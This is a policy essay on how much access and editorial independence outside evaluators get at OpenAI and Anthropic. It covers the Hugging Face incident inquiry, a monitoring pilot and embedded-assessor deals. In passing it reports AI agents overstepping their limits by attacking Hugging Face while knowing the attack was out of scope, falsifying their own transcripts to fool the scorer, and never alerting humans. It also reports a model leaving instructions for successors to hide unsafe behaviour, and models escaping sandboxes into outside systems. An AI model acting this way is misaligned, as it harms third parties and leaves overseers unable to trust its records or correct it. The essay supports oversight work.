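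A developer can cite a narrow inquiry in response to broader questions. When Representative Casar asked OpenAI for its logs, the company referred him to several documents, including the METR and Redwood report. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) called this response insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. The investigators had seen over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they had no power to give them to Congress.

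### From two days to six

OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but they spent six days there over three visits. METR published an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the next draft said about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Probably covers a minority of the relevant activity |
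| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Covers the vast majority of the relevant activity |

OpenAI had selected the first transcripts itself by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked for more and got about 200 more transcripts, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. They sent OpenAI a draft on 1 August saying they did not know how complete the data was. OpenAI commented the next day and invited them back.

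On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set of data, but told OpenAI they were happy to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting everything would take much longer.

During the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three, so in the draft they sent on 7 August they warned that they could be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and invited the investigators back to read a fuller set.

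The investigators received that set only on the third visit. OpenAI had selected it with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board, so they no longer had to trust OpenAI's judgement about which agents mattered. When they repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced each one.

Only on the third visit did the investigators learn, from the extra data, that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, making the record show one command while a different one ran. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases they saw were small tests, but these cases bear directly on one of the inquiry's seven questions, whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. If the inquiry had ended on 31 July as planned, the public report would have omitted these cases.

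Sharing drafts seems to have helped. The investigators sent OpenAI six versions and received four rounds of comments. Because each early version described the gaps in the evidence, OpenAI could expect the published report to describe them too unless it supplied more data. An evaluator with no right to demand evidence can still put some pressure on a developer this way, but only if the developer cares how the report will look. OpenAI broke no agreement when it turned down the broader request on 3 August.

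The investigators also lost access to the evidence whenever they left the building, and they did much of the writing elsewhere. In one anecdote, they had to piece together a message from two fragments, and they told readers they were not confident they had done it correctly because they could not go back to check the evidence.

OpenAI did not show the investigators its own report on the incident, which drew partly on their work, so they could not check it or comment on it before publication. Both reports came out on 26 August, by which time OpenAI had read several versions of the investigators' report.

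### What OpenAI removed and what the authors changed

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the inquiry's scope and terms in general. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, a right so broad that it came close to a right to approve what the investigators published.

The investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on wording that would tell readers where OpenAI had removed something. They also put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, as METR had done in its Frontier Risk Report. The statement was meant to show whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and it said that OpenAI had not.

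OpenAI gave intellectual property as its reason for most of the redactions that METR described:

- It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The private version had over 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.
- It removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack.
- It removed some figures, including details of how long the transcripts were.
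- It removed details of how and how often the agents' working environments reset, along with some of the methods used to study these resets. The investigators added that they might have rounded some counts in a way they were deliberately not describing.

The limit of thirty extracts kept some evidence from readers. In one passage, an agent wondered whether falsifying its transcript would fool the scorer. The investigators had not chosen this passage as an extract, and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, so readers got only a one-line description and could not judge the agent's words for themselves.

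The missing context about the research model is probably the more serious loss, because readers wondering whether this could happen again would want to know how OpenAI trained the model. The summary statement that nothing important is missing does not address that concern. It covers only information important to the investigators' conclusions, and how training produced the behaviour was out of scope. Investigators can more easily make such a statement truthfully when their scope is narrow.

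OpenAI's comments went beyond confidentiality, and in response the authors made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In June, by contrast, METR (2026) said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report had not changed its tone. OpenAI had no formal right to demand the new edits. The authors chose to make them, while OpenAI controlled both the redactions and any further visits.

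Some of the changes were surely improvements. OpenAI knew how it had assembled the data, and when it rechecked the 15 messages from the second visit, it traced six, while the investigators had traced three. Changes of emphasis are harder to assess. They affect what readers see first, and most readers will not get much further in a report of more than 70 pages. The authors did not list the edits, so outsiders cannot compare the versions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it gave readers more information by publishing how many issues it had raised before and after Anthropic's revisions.

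The authors say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions on the seven questions. Even if OpenAI's comments softened the report, it still contains a good deal of damaging material. It opens with the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face and soon turns to their attempts to tamper with transcripts. Later it describes agents that recognised the attack as out of scope and carried on, and it says that none of them tried to alert a human.

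### The fear of not being asked back

METR had already acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships with companies affected its work. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR repeated the point and added that it also wants to avoid discouraging companies from volunteering information about incidents. The investigators had been "consciously aware" that their report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

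The first worry in this footnote is about METR's own access, and is a fairly ordinary conflict of interest. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and "know that it comes at a cost". The second worry is that a harsh report could make every developer less willing to give any outsider access. An evaluator might have this second worry even if it never expected to work with OpenAI again.

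The usual safeguards do little about the second worry. METR took no fee, but that did not remove the worry, and a ban on owning shares or a cooling-off period would not have helped either. An evaluator that cares a lot about safety may feel this pressure more strongly, because it has more reason to want future incidents investigated. Holding back a little could look like the responsible choice, and it may sometimes be the right one if the alternative is that the next developer investigates itself in private. But readers then get a report that the evaluator has partly shaped to influence developers, and they will probably read it as a plain account of what happened.

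Disclosing this pressure lets readers discount the findings, but they cannot tell whether it affected one sentence or many, so they do not know how much to discount. Disclosure also does not remove the pressure. The investigators had already made their judgement calls when they told readers about them, and they would face the same choice next time.

The pressure could hardly have changed the number of messages on the board. It could more easily have affected which adjectives the authors used, which unflattering details they left out and which redactions they disputed. Their praise for OpenAI is especially likely to have been influenced. They called the exercise an "excellent precedent" and thanked the company for being forthcoming. They may well have meant it, since OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them better data, but an evaluator that wanted another invitation would also write such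 praise.

The pressure may also have affected the summary statement, which is more troubling. Whether a redacted detail was "important to our conclusions" is a judgement call about redaction, and the authors say that their worries influenced such calls. Readers therefore cannot use the statement to check for the pressure.

The admission counts in the authors' favour, because an evaluator that only wanted to please OpenAI would have left it out. It may also help lawmakers see what happens when developers can decide whether anyone investigates them. But to help readers of this report, the authors would have had to say which passages they changed and why, or let someone with no stake in future invitations compare the drafts.

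### The monitoring pilot

METR and Redwood were doing a second job at OpenAI at the same time, on more restrictive terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. CNA described the arrangements when the two organisations published a summary on 22 October.

The researchers could see OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two organizations could not independently disclose those redactions.

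| | Hugging Face inquiry | Monitoring pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Work at OpenAI | 29 July to 16 August, in three visits | 21 July to 11 August |
| Public document | Report of more than 70 pages | Broad summary |
| OpenAI's power over the text | Could redact any non-public information | Could redact sensitive information |
| What readers learn about redactions | Many marked in the text, plus a summary statement | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
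| Time from end of work to publication | 10 days | About 10 weeks |

One good reason to keep most of the pilot's findings private is that the details could help someone evade the monitoring. METR and Redwood said they had not intended the pilot to make the system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, which relayed a CNBC report. A private report can also be franker because the developer has less reason to fear embarrassment, and this one may well have improved OpenAI's monitoring.

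This does not explain why the researchers could not disclose the redactions. They could have said that OpenAI had removed something important to their conclusions without revealing any vulnerability. Without that statement, readers of the summary cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a dangerous technical detail, an embarrassing finding or nothing at all. OpenAI told Reuters earlier in October that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The pilot did not follow that practice, perhaps because the parties had settled its terms months before.

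OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production. They published this claim and noted that they had not verified it. The public therefore knows that outsiders found real problems, but has only OpenAI's word that it has dealt with them, and cannot conclude that the monitoring system now works well.

METR and Redwood were open about these restrictions and said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI has since moved in that direction with at least one evaluator, Apollo Research. A November agreement, quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allows Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

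## Anthropic's embedded evaluators and the choice of Accenture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring a team of outside evaluators into the company and give them ongoing access much like an employee's (Amodei, 2026). The team would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices and kept its commitments. It would also report incidents and help assess whether Anthropic's models and training methods were producing the behaviour people intend.

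Amodei also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

He compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The comparison holds for access but little else. A bank does not choose its supervisors, who keep most of what they learn confidential and answer to a regulator that can order the bank to change. Anthropic's evaluators cannot order changes, so they have little influence unless they can publish. Editorial control therefore matters more for them than for bank supervisors.

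### The October talks

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control as of 5 October. OpenAI had said in September that assessors should have "editorial independence". By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Reuters reported no similar change at OpenAI.

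Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate and the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that it only redacted confidential information.

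Neither company fully denied the story. Anthropic objected that it did not describe all its talks, so it could have been true of some. OpenAI's denial concerned approval of a report's full text, but a company can control much of a report without approving all of it. Reuters had seen a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and OpenAI's published contract terms define confidential information very broadly.

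Reuters' sources may have had their own reasons to talk, since a public dispute over editorial control would help evaluators in a negotiation. Evaluators had few other ways to apply pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power". But Anthropic's position had apparently begun to shift before the story came out, so publicity cannot fully explain the shift.

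### Better terms for METR than for newcomers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models.

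Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It could require narrowly defined redactions, and METR could question these in public without revealing what Anthropic had removed. In a later version of the Reuters story, METR said its report would describe the scope of the work, its access and other limitations.

These terms are much better than those METR and Redwood had for the Hugging Face inquiry, and they come close to the narrow redaction right that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Much still depends on who decides whether a sentence falls under the contract's definitions.

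Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may object in public | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

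Anthropic has some reason to be more careful with newcomers. An evaluator that has never worked with a company's internal systems is more likely to misread them, and less likely to notice that a harmless-looking detail is sensitive. But Anthropic can address both problems by checking the draft for factual errors and redacting sensitive details, neither of which requires the power to stop the report.

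The tiers also give a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can block SecureBio's report, and it said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Readers cannot know whether this affects what SecureBio writes.

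SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, so it is not much of a newcomer either. If the approval right is a form of probation, it ought to have an end date. Anthropic could let the right lapse after a fixed number of reports without a leak, whatever the reports concluded. Evaluators would then not need to please the company to be freed from the approval requirement.

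It is harder to say whether the first tier breaks Amodei's promise, which was about embedded evaluators. An outside group doing one narrow review is not really embedded. That defence does not work for Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic introduced in September as an embedded evaluator with access comparable to an employee's. In October, Anthropic said all its evaluator partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. If Anthropic counts Accenture as a new evaluator, it can approve or refuse Accenture's reports too.

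### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Anthropic published *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work of testing models and their safeguards, trying to make the models misbehave, and assessing their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation.

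Accenture has three financial ties to Anthropic that could affect its judgement: the fee, a joint sales business and the planned investment.

Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. It defended this by citing the "importance and urgency of this work", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but also said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic was paying for an arrangement it did not itself consider ideal.

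The fee may be the least serious of the three ties. Accenture is one of the world's largest consulting firms, so Anthropic's payments are unlikely to approach the share of revenue at which other professions start to worry about independence. Losing Anthropic as a client would barely affect Accenture as a whole, but it might matter more to the people at Faculty, because the evaluation could be a large part of their unit's work.

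The second tie is harder to defend because one part of Accenture helps sell Claude, Anthropic's family of models, while another tells the public whether Claude is safe. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the two companies already had a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. NPR described its purpose as promoting the use of Anthropic's AI tools in businesses.

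Suppose Faculty found that Claude's safeguards failed when a company connected the model to its internal records. Accenture's consultants might be selling that kind of system. If the finding were published, Anthropic could lose customers, and Accenture could lose the consulting work that comes with them. Paying Faculty a flat fee in advance would not prevent this conflict of interest, because the loss would fall on a different part of Accenture.

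Accenture does have a reason to find dangerous flaws early, because it would not want its clients to suffer a disaster with a product it had recommended. But it could prevent that by telling Anthropic privately and waiting for a repair, so its commercial interest in finding a flaw is stronger than its interest in publishing one.

The investment also gives Accenture competing incentives. If it puts $1 billion into evaluation, it will want other developers to hire it, and the agreement is non-exclusive so that it can work for them. A reputation for rigour would help it win work if governments or insurers chose the evaluators. At present developers choose, and they may prefer an evaluator that did not embarrass its last client.

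Anthropic justified its choice of Accenture partly by the firm's experience, saying that Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI in many industries and that this practical knowledge informs its approach to safety. This is a reasonable point, since a laboratory test can miss problems that arise in a hospital or a bank. But Accenture gets this knowledge from the same line of work that creates the conflict of interest.

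The argument from scale is better. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's six people could not audit a frontier company. They would get an employee's access and an employee's volume of documents, and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A firm of Accenture's size can hire and train many more people than a nonprofit funded by donations, and probably faster.

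Anthropic also pointed out that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there was no settled way to fund them. It planned to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators, and METR is using its own money. If an unpaid nonprofit and a paid consultancy examined the same models, comparing their findings would provide useful evidence about whether payment matters. The comparison would not be fair, though, if METR could publish freely and Faculty could not.

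The lack of standards explains why Anthropic had to improvise, but not why it chose a business partner. On the day of the announcement, AI researchers called in a public letter for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a somewhat different test, that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could argue that it does not depend on Anthropic, but it could hardly deny doing other business with the company.

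Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". By that standard, the companies made a poor start. When NPR asked about the other business relationship, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention the potential conflict. They could have disclosed how much the joint group earns and whether anyone at Faculty has a stake in its sales, and doing so would have exposed almost none of either company's secrets.

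Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. For Accenture, the answer probably depends less on the honesty of Faculty's staff than on what an outsider could check. A reader who knows about Accenture's joint business with Anthropic will want someone else to confirm a Faculty report that Claude is safe. The same reader has good reason to believe a report of serious danger, because publishing it goes against Accenture's commercial interest, but will see that report only if Anthropic has no power to stop it.

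### Protecting trade secrets

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that an evaluator's staff could take what they learn to a rival. This is a serious concern because someone who spends months inside a developer may learn how it trains its models, what failed and how much computing power it uses, and will still know this after leaving. The few people qualified for the work are also the people rivals want to hire. Both companies were seeking very high valuations, so a leak could be expensive.

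Evaluators remember what they saw even if their report is redacted, so the companies have a better case for controls on evaluators' staff than for control over the report's text. Reuters described two such controls under discussion. The developer's employees would observe the evaluators as they work, and evaluators embedded at one developer would be barred from working at another at the same time.

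An escort can stop evaluators from copying files, but also learns which files they open and which questions they ask. The developer could then prepare its reply before the evaluators have written a draft. Employees are also less likely to admit that a safety rule is routinely ignored if a colleague is listening. METR and Redwood accepted escorts during their monitoring pilot at OpenAI, but they were mainly testing a technical system, and escorts would do more harm in an inquiry into how a company behaves.

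The developer could protect its files in less intrusive ways. It could issue evaluators its own laptops, block copying, and use escorts only for the few rooms or systems that hold the most valuable material. It could also record what evaluators open but look at the records only if it suspected a leak. These measures would not stop an evaluator from remembering a good idea, but escorting evaluators everywhere would not prevent that either.

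The effect of the second measure depends on whether it applies to people or to organisations. Barring a researcher from being embedded at two developers at once seems reasonable, and a waiting period before they work with a rival might be too. Barring the whole organisation would be much worse, because an evaluator that could work with only one developer would depend on it completely for fees or access. Such an evaluator also could not have produced anything like METR's Frontier Risk Report, which drew on evidence from four companies. Anthropic does not insist on such a bar for every evaluator, since its deal with Accenture is non-exclusive.

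Anthropic used a different solution with METR. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, and it has the embedded team kept separate from other METR staff. This allows METR as an organisation to keep working with OpenAI.

Because of the wall, the six evaluators' colleagues know nothing about Anthropic's systems and cannot tell them when they have missed something or been too easy on the company. The six can discuss the details with few people outside Anthropic, which adds to the usual risk that auditors become too sympathetic to the company they audit. The usual remedy is rotation, but each new member would also learn the company's secrets, so a company worried about leaks will want as little rotation as possible.

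Withholding the architecture could also weaken a finding about risk. How much a model's chain of thought reveals depends in part on whether its design lets it do complicated thinking without writing anything down. METR could ask Anthropic to attest to whether it does, but couldn't check the answer.

A person with experience of dealing with the companies told Reuters that this overlap between secrets and safety evidence is a common source of disputes. METR's right to object publicly helps with redactions, because METR has read whatever Anthropic removes. It helps less with the architecture, because METR can tell readers that it did not see the architecture but not whether seeing it would have changed the conclusion.

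### What METR has done with its access

METR had worked on somewhat different terms when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 earlier in the autumn. Tom's Guide reported that METR took no payment, that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and that METR approved the final text. METR could therefore refuse any edit it disliked, but readers cannot tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic reworded.

METR has also continued to criticise Anthropic. According to TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by late October METR had questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report while affirming that the risk was low. METR had also objected to Anthropic's reasoning in earlier reviews without reporting a high risk.

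Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company uses to register shares for sale to the public in the United States. A finding of high risk would now cost Anthropic more, because a damaging report shortly before the sale could lower the share price. But American securities law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, so suppressing a finding could create legal trouble that a private company might not have faced.

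METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents should be a harder test than a review of a risk report. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off, then got into outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that TheZvi reproduced.

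METR may therefore have to say whether Anthropic's first explanation was wrong. To do that properly, it would need to examine how training shaped the models' behaviour, as METR recommends in its own proposals for investigating incidents. OpenAI kept that question out of the Hugging Face inquiry. Under its October terms, Anthropic cannot veto findings about incidents, but the terms exclude legally privileged information. Companies often have their lawyers direct internal investigations after incidents, which can make the findings privileged. If Anthropic did so here, METR could be free to publish whatever it found but unable to read the company's own account of what happened.

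## OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge on the day Amodei made it. On 12 September 2026 he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations it calls embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

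The agreements offer less access than Altman promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that evaluators would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Employees usually have fairly broad access to a company's systems, with some areas closed off, whereas the four evaluators get what OpenAI agrees their defined task requires.

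OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under a White House accord. TheZvi pointed out that it did not mention Altman's pledge.

In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators need "employee-equivalent access". It notes that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models and how it responds to bad behaviour, which these tests cannot show.

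### Four tasks and four sets of terms

Apollo is looking for what it calls subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under human control. OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. During training, the model began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

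Apollo will assess four claims in two stages:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how its models behave after training. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, and will use it to monitor and debug training runs.

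The table compares the terms. "Not reported" marks terms that are missing from the coverage by ITPro, Mother Jones, Infobae (*OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*, 2026) and Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). The contracts may well specify them.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
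|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Look for bad behaviour in one large training run; test OpenAI's monitoring | Find gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitor and debug training runs |
| Duration | Four months | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Access | Agreed models, saved versions, data and monitoring records | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | Models and safety documents that OpenAI approves | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
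| Staff to interview | OpenAI chooses; Apollo may suggest names | Not reported | OpenAI approves them in advance | Not reported |
| Payment | Not reported | None, under METR's general policy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Publication | Two public reports | May publish findings | May publish findings | Will publish findings as the work progresses |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |

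Payment is the largest gap in the table. OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer to pay every assessor, so the three evaluators other than METR may well be accepting payment. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* do cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

METR has more freedom than it had in the Hugging Face inquiry, where it agreed to seven questions in advance. Within the chosen training run, it can set its own priorities, search the records freely and design experiments to make the model misbehave. But OpenAI conceded in a footnote, reported by Mother Jones, that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI had also agreed only provisionally to METR's second task, another test of its monitoring.

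### What Apollo can publish

Apollo has published the most about its terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI and produce two public reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and the other on the remaining three claims. Each report will set out the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

OpenAI can have confidential information redacted from these reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose Apollo finds that a training run rewarded a model for hiding failed tests. Apollo could publish that conclusion, but OpenAI could remove the figures and examples that support it. Readers would then have to trust the finding without seeing the evidence, so Apollo's independence would matter more.

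These terms are still much better than the ones METR accepted in June for its GPT-5.6 Sol report, because Apollo has not said that OpenAI can block its conclusions.

OpenAI may not redact a finding because it is unfavourable, but its motive is hard to prove when almost any passage could count as confidential. Apollo gets better protection from its right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. If OpenAI removed the main evidence for a damaging finding, Apollo could tell readers that this evidence existed and had convinced it, without having to prove why OpenAI removed it.

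Apollo wrote that OpenAI "may request" redactions, which could mean that Apollo can refuse them. But according to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that evaluators could publish after it had redacted confidential information. OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for resolving disputes, and evaluators' control over what they publish will depend largely on who makes the final decision.

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo. UA.News reported that it may do so for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but again not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may not know that a withheld document exists.

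Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work "meta-transparency". The right covers missing access as well as redactions, so Apollo can at least tell readers which records it requested but did not get.

### What happens to an employee's remark

Apollo may not publish information from its discussions with employees unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

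OpenAI decides which employees are authorised to discuss confidential matters with Apollo. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before they can have a substantive conversation. Apollo would want to know if a team had switched off a monitoring system for three days because it was slowing down a training run, but an engineer on that team who wasn't authorised might well decide to say nothing.

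If she is on the list, she can tell Apollo about the three days in an interview, and the terms require a record of formal conversations like this one. Apollo cannot yet publish anything she tells it about them.

Apollo would probably look at the monitoring records next. If they show a three-day gap, Apollo can report it without relying on the engineer, though OpenAI might still redact the system's name or the exact dates. Her remark would still have helped, because Apollo might never have looked at those three days without it.

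If the records are missing, unclear or outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the whole account, which Apollo could then publish as OpenAI's formal statement. Or OpenAI might offer a milder statement, such as that the system was "briefly offline for maintenance". Apollo would then have to decide whether to publish that wording, knowing that the engineer had described what happened differently.

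Finally, OpenAI might refuse to attest. Apollo could then report the refusal but not the remark, and how much readers learned would depend on how specific Apollo could be. Readers would know roughly what to worry about if Apollo could write "OpenAI declined to attest that its monitoring ran throughout training," but they would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation."

The rule has some justification. Employees can be wrong, out of date or repeating gossip, so an evaluator that published every remark would make mistakes. OpenAI also needs to let its staff talk freely without everything they say becoming a public company statement. But an ordinary factual check would address much of this concern. Apollo could tell OpenAI what it had heard, consider the reply, and publish the account as one employee's unconfirmed claim alongside the company's denial.

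The rule is also weakest when assessors interview employees to check a company's answers, which is when interviews are most useful. METR asked for this kind of interview when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, and it wanted to speak to employees who had not seen the company's answers. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee contradicted an attestation, Apollo would have reason to doubt it. But if Apollo could not confirm her account another way, it could not publish what she said without a new attestation from the same company.

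OpenAI may have legal reasons to refuse even when a remark is accurate. ITPro reported that California sued the company in the week of the announcement, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". A formal statement that OpenAI had switched off a monitor could become evidence in that case, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise against making it. A refusal is therefore worth noting, but it does not necessarily mean that the company is hiding something worse than it has admitted.

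### Three dismissals in October

The request for an attestation could also expose the engineer. OpenAI chose who Apollo could talk to, and there is a record of the interviews, so the company could quickly work out who had mentioned the monitor.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

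Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio. His job had therefore involved discussing sensitive matters with outsiders, which may have been hard to distinguish from breaking a confidentiality rule.

The two explanations could both be true. An employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has authorised may be breaking a rule on sensitive information. The two sides' statements to the press don't settle whether the dismissals were fair. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what the employees shared, with whom, and what their managers had told them they could share.

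Even if OpenAI acted properly, the dismissals may have made other employees afraid to talk. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is fairly weak evidence about the mood inside OpenAI, because he was describing other people's fears and had a grievance.

OpenAI could reduce that fear with a written promise not to punish anyone for speaking to an embedded evaluator in good faith. The safe harbours that researchers have proposed for AI testing protect evaluators from lawsuits but don't protect employees from dismissal. An evaluator could also ask to interview a random sample of staff, which would make it harder to trace any one remark to its source.

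### Whether the access is employee-like

In Boise State Public Radio's coverage of the programme, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked readers to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

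Her point about interviews is practical. An evaluator decides what to examine based on what it already knows, and employees can tell it what it has missed. If OpenAI picks the employees, it may choose those who know the agreed topic best, but they are unlikely to be the people most worried about a different problem. Apollo's right to suggest names helps only if Apollo already knows of the right person.

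Slack is similarly useful because employees write most of their messages for each other rather than for evaluators, so the messages can show which warnings people raised and how managers responded. The messages also cover personal, legal and customer matters that have little to do with safety, and few employees can read every channel. OpenAI would have a good case for withholding some of this, but it could still let evaluators search the channels where staff discuss training runs and incidents.

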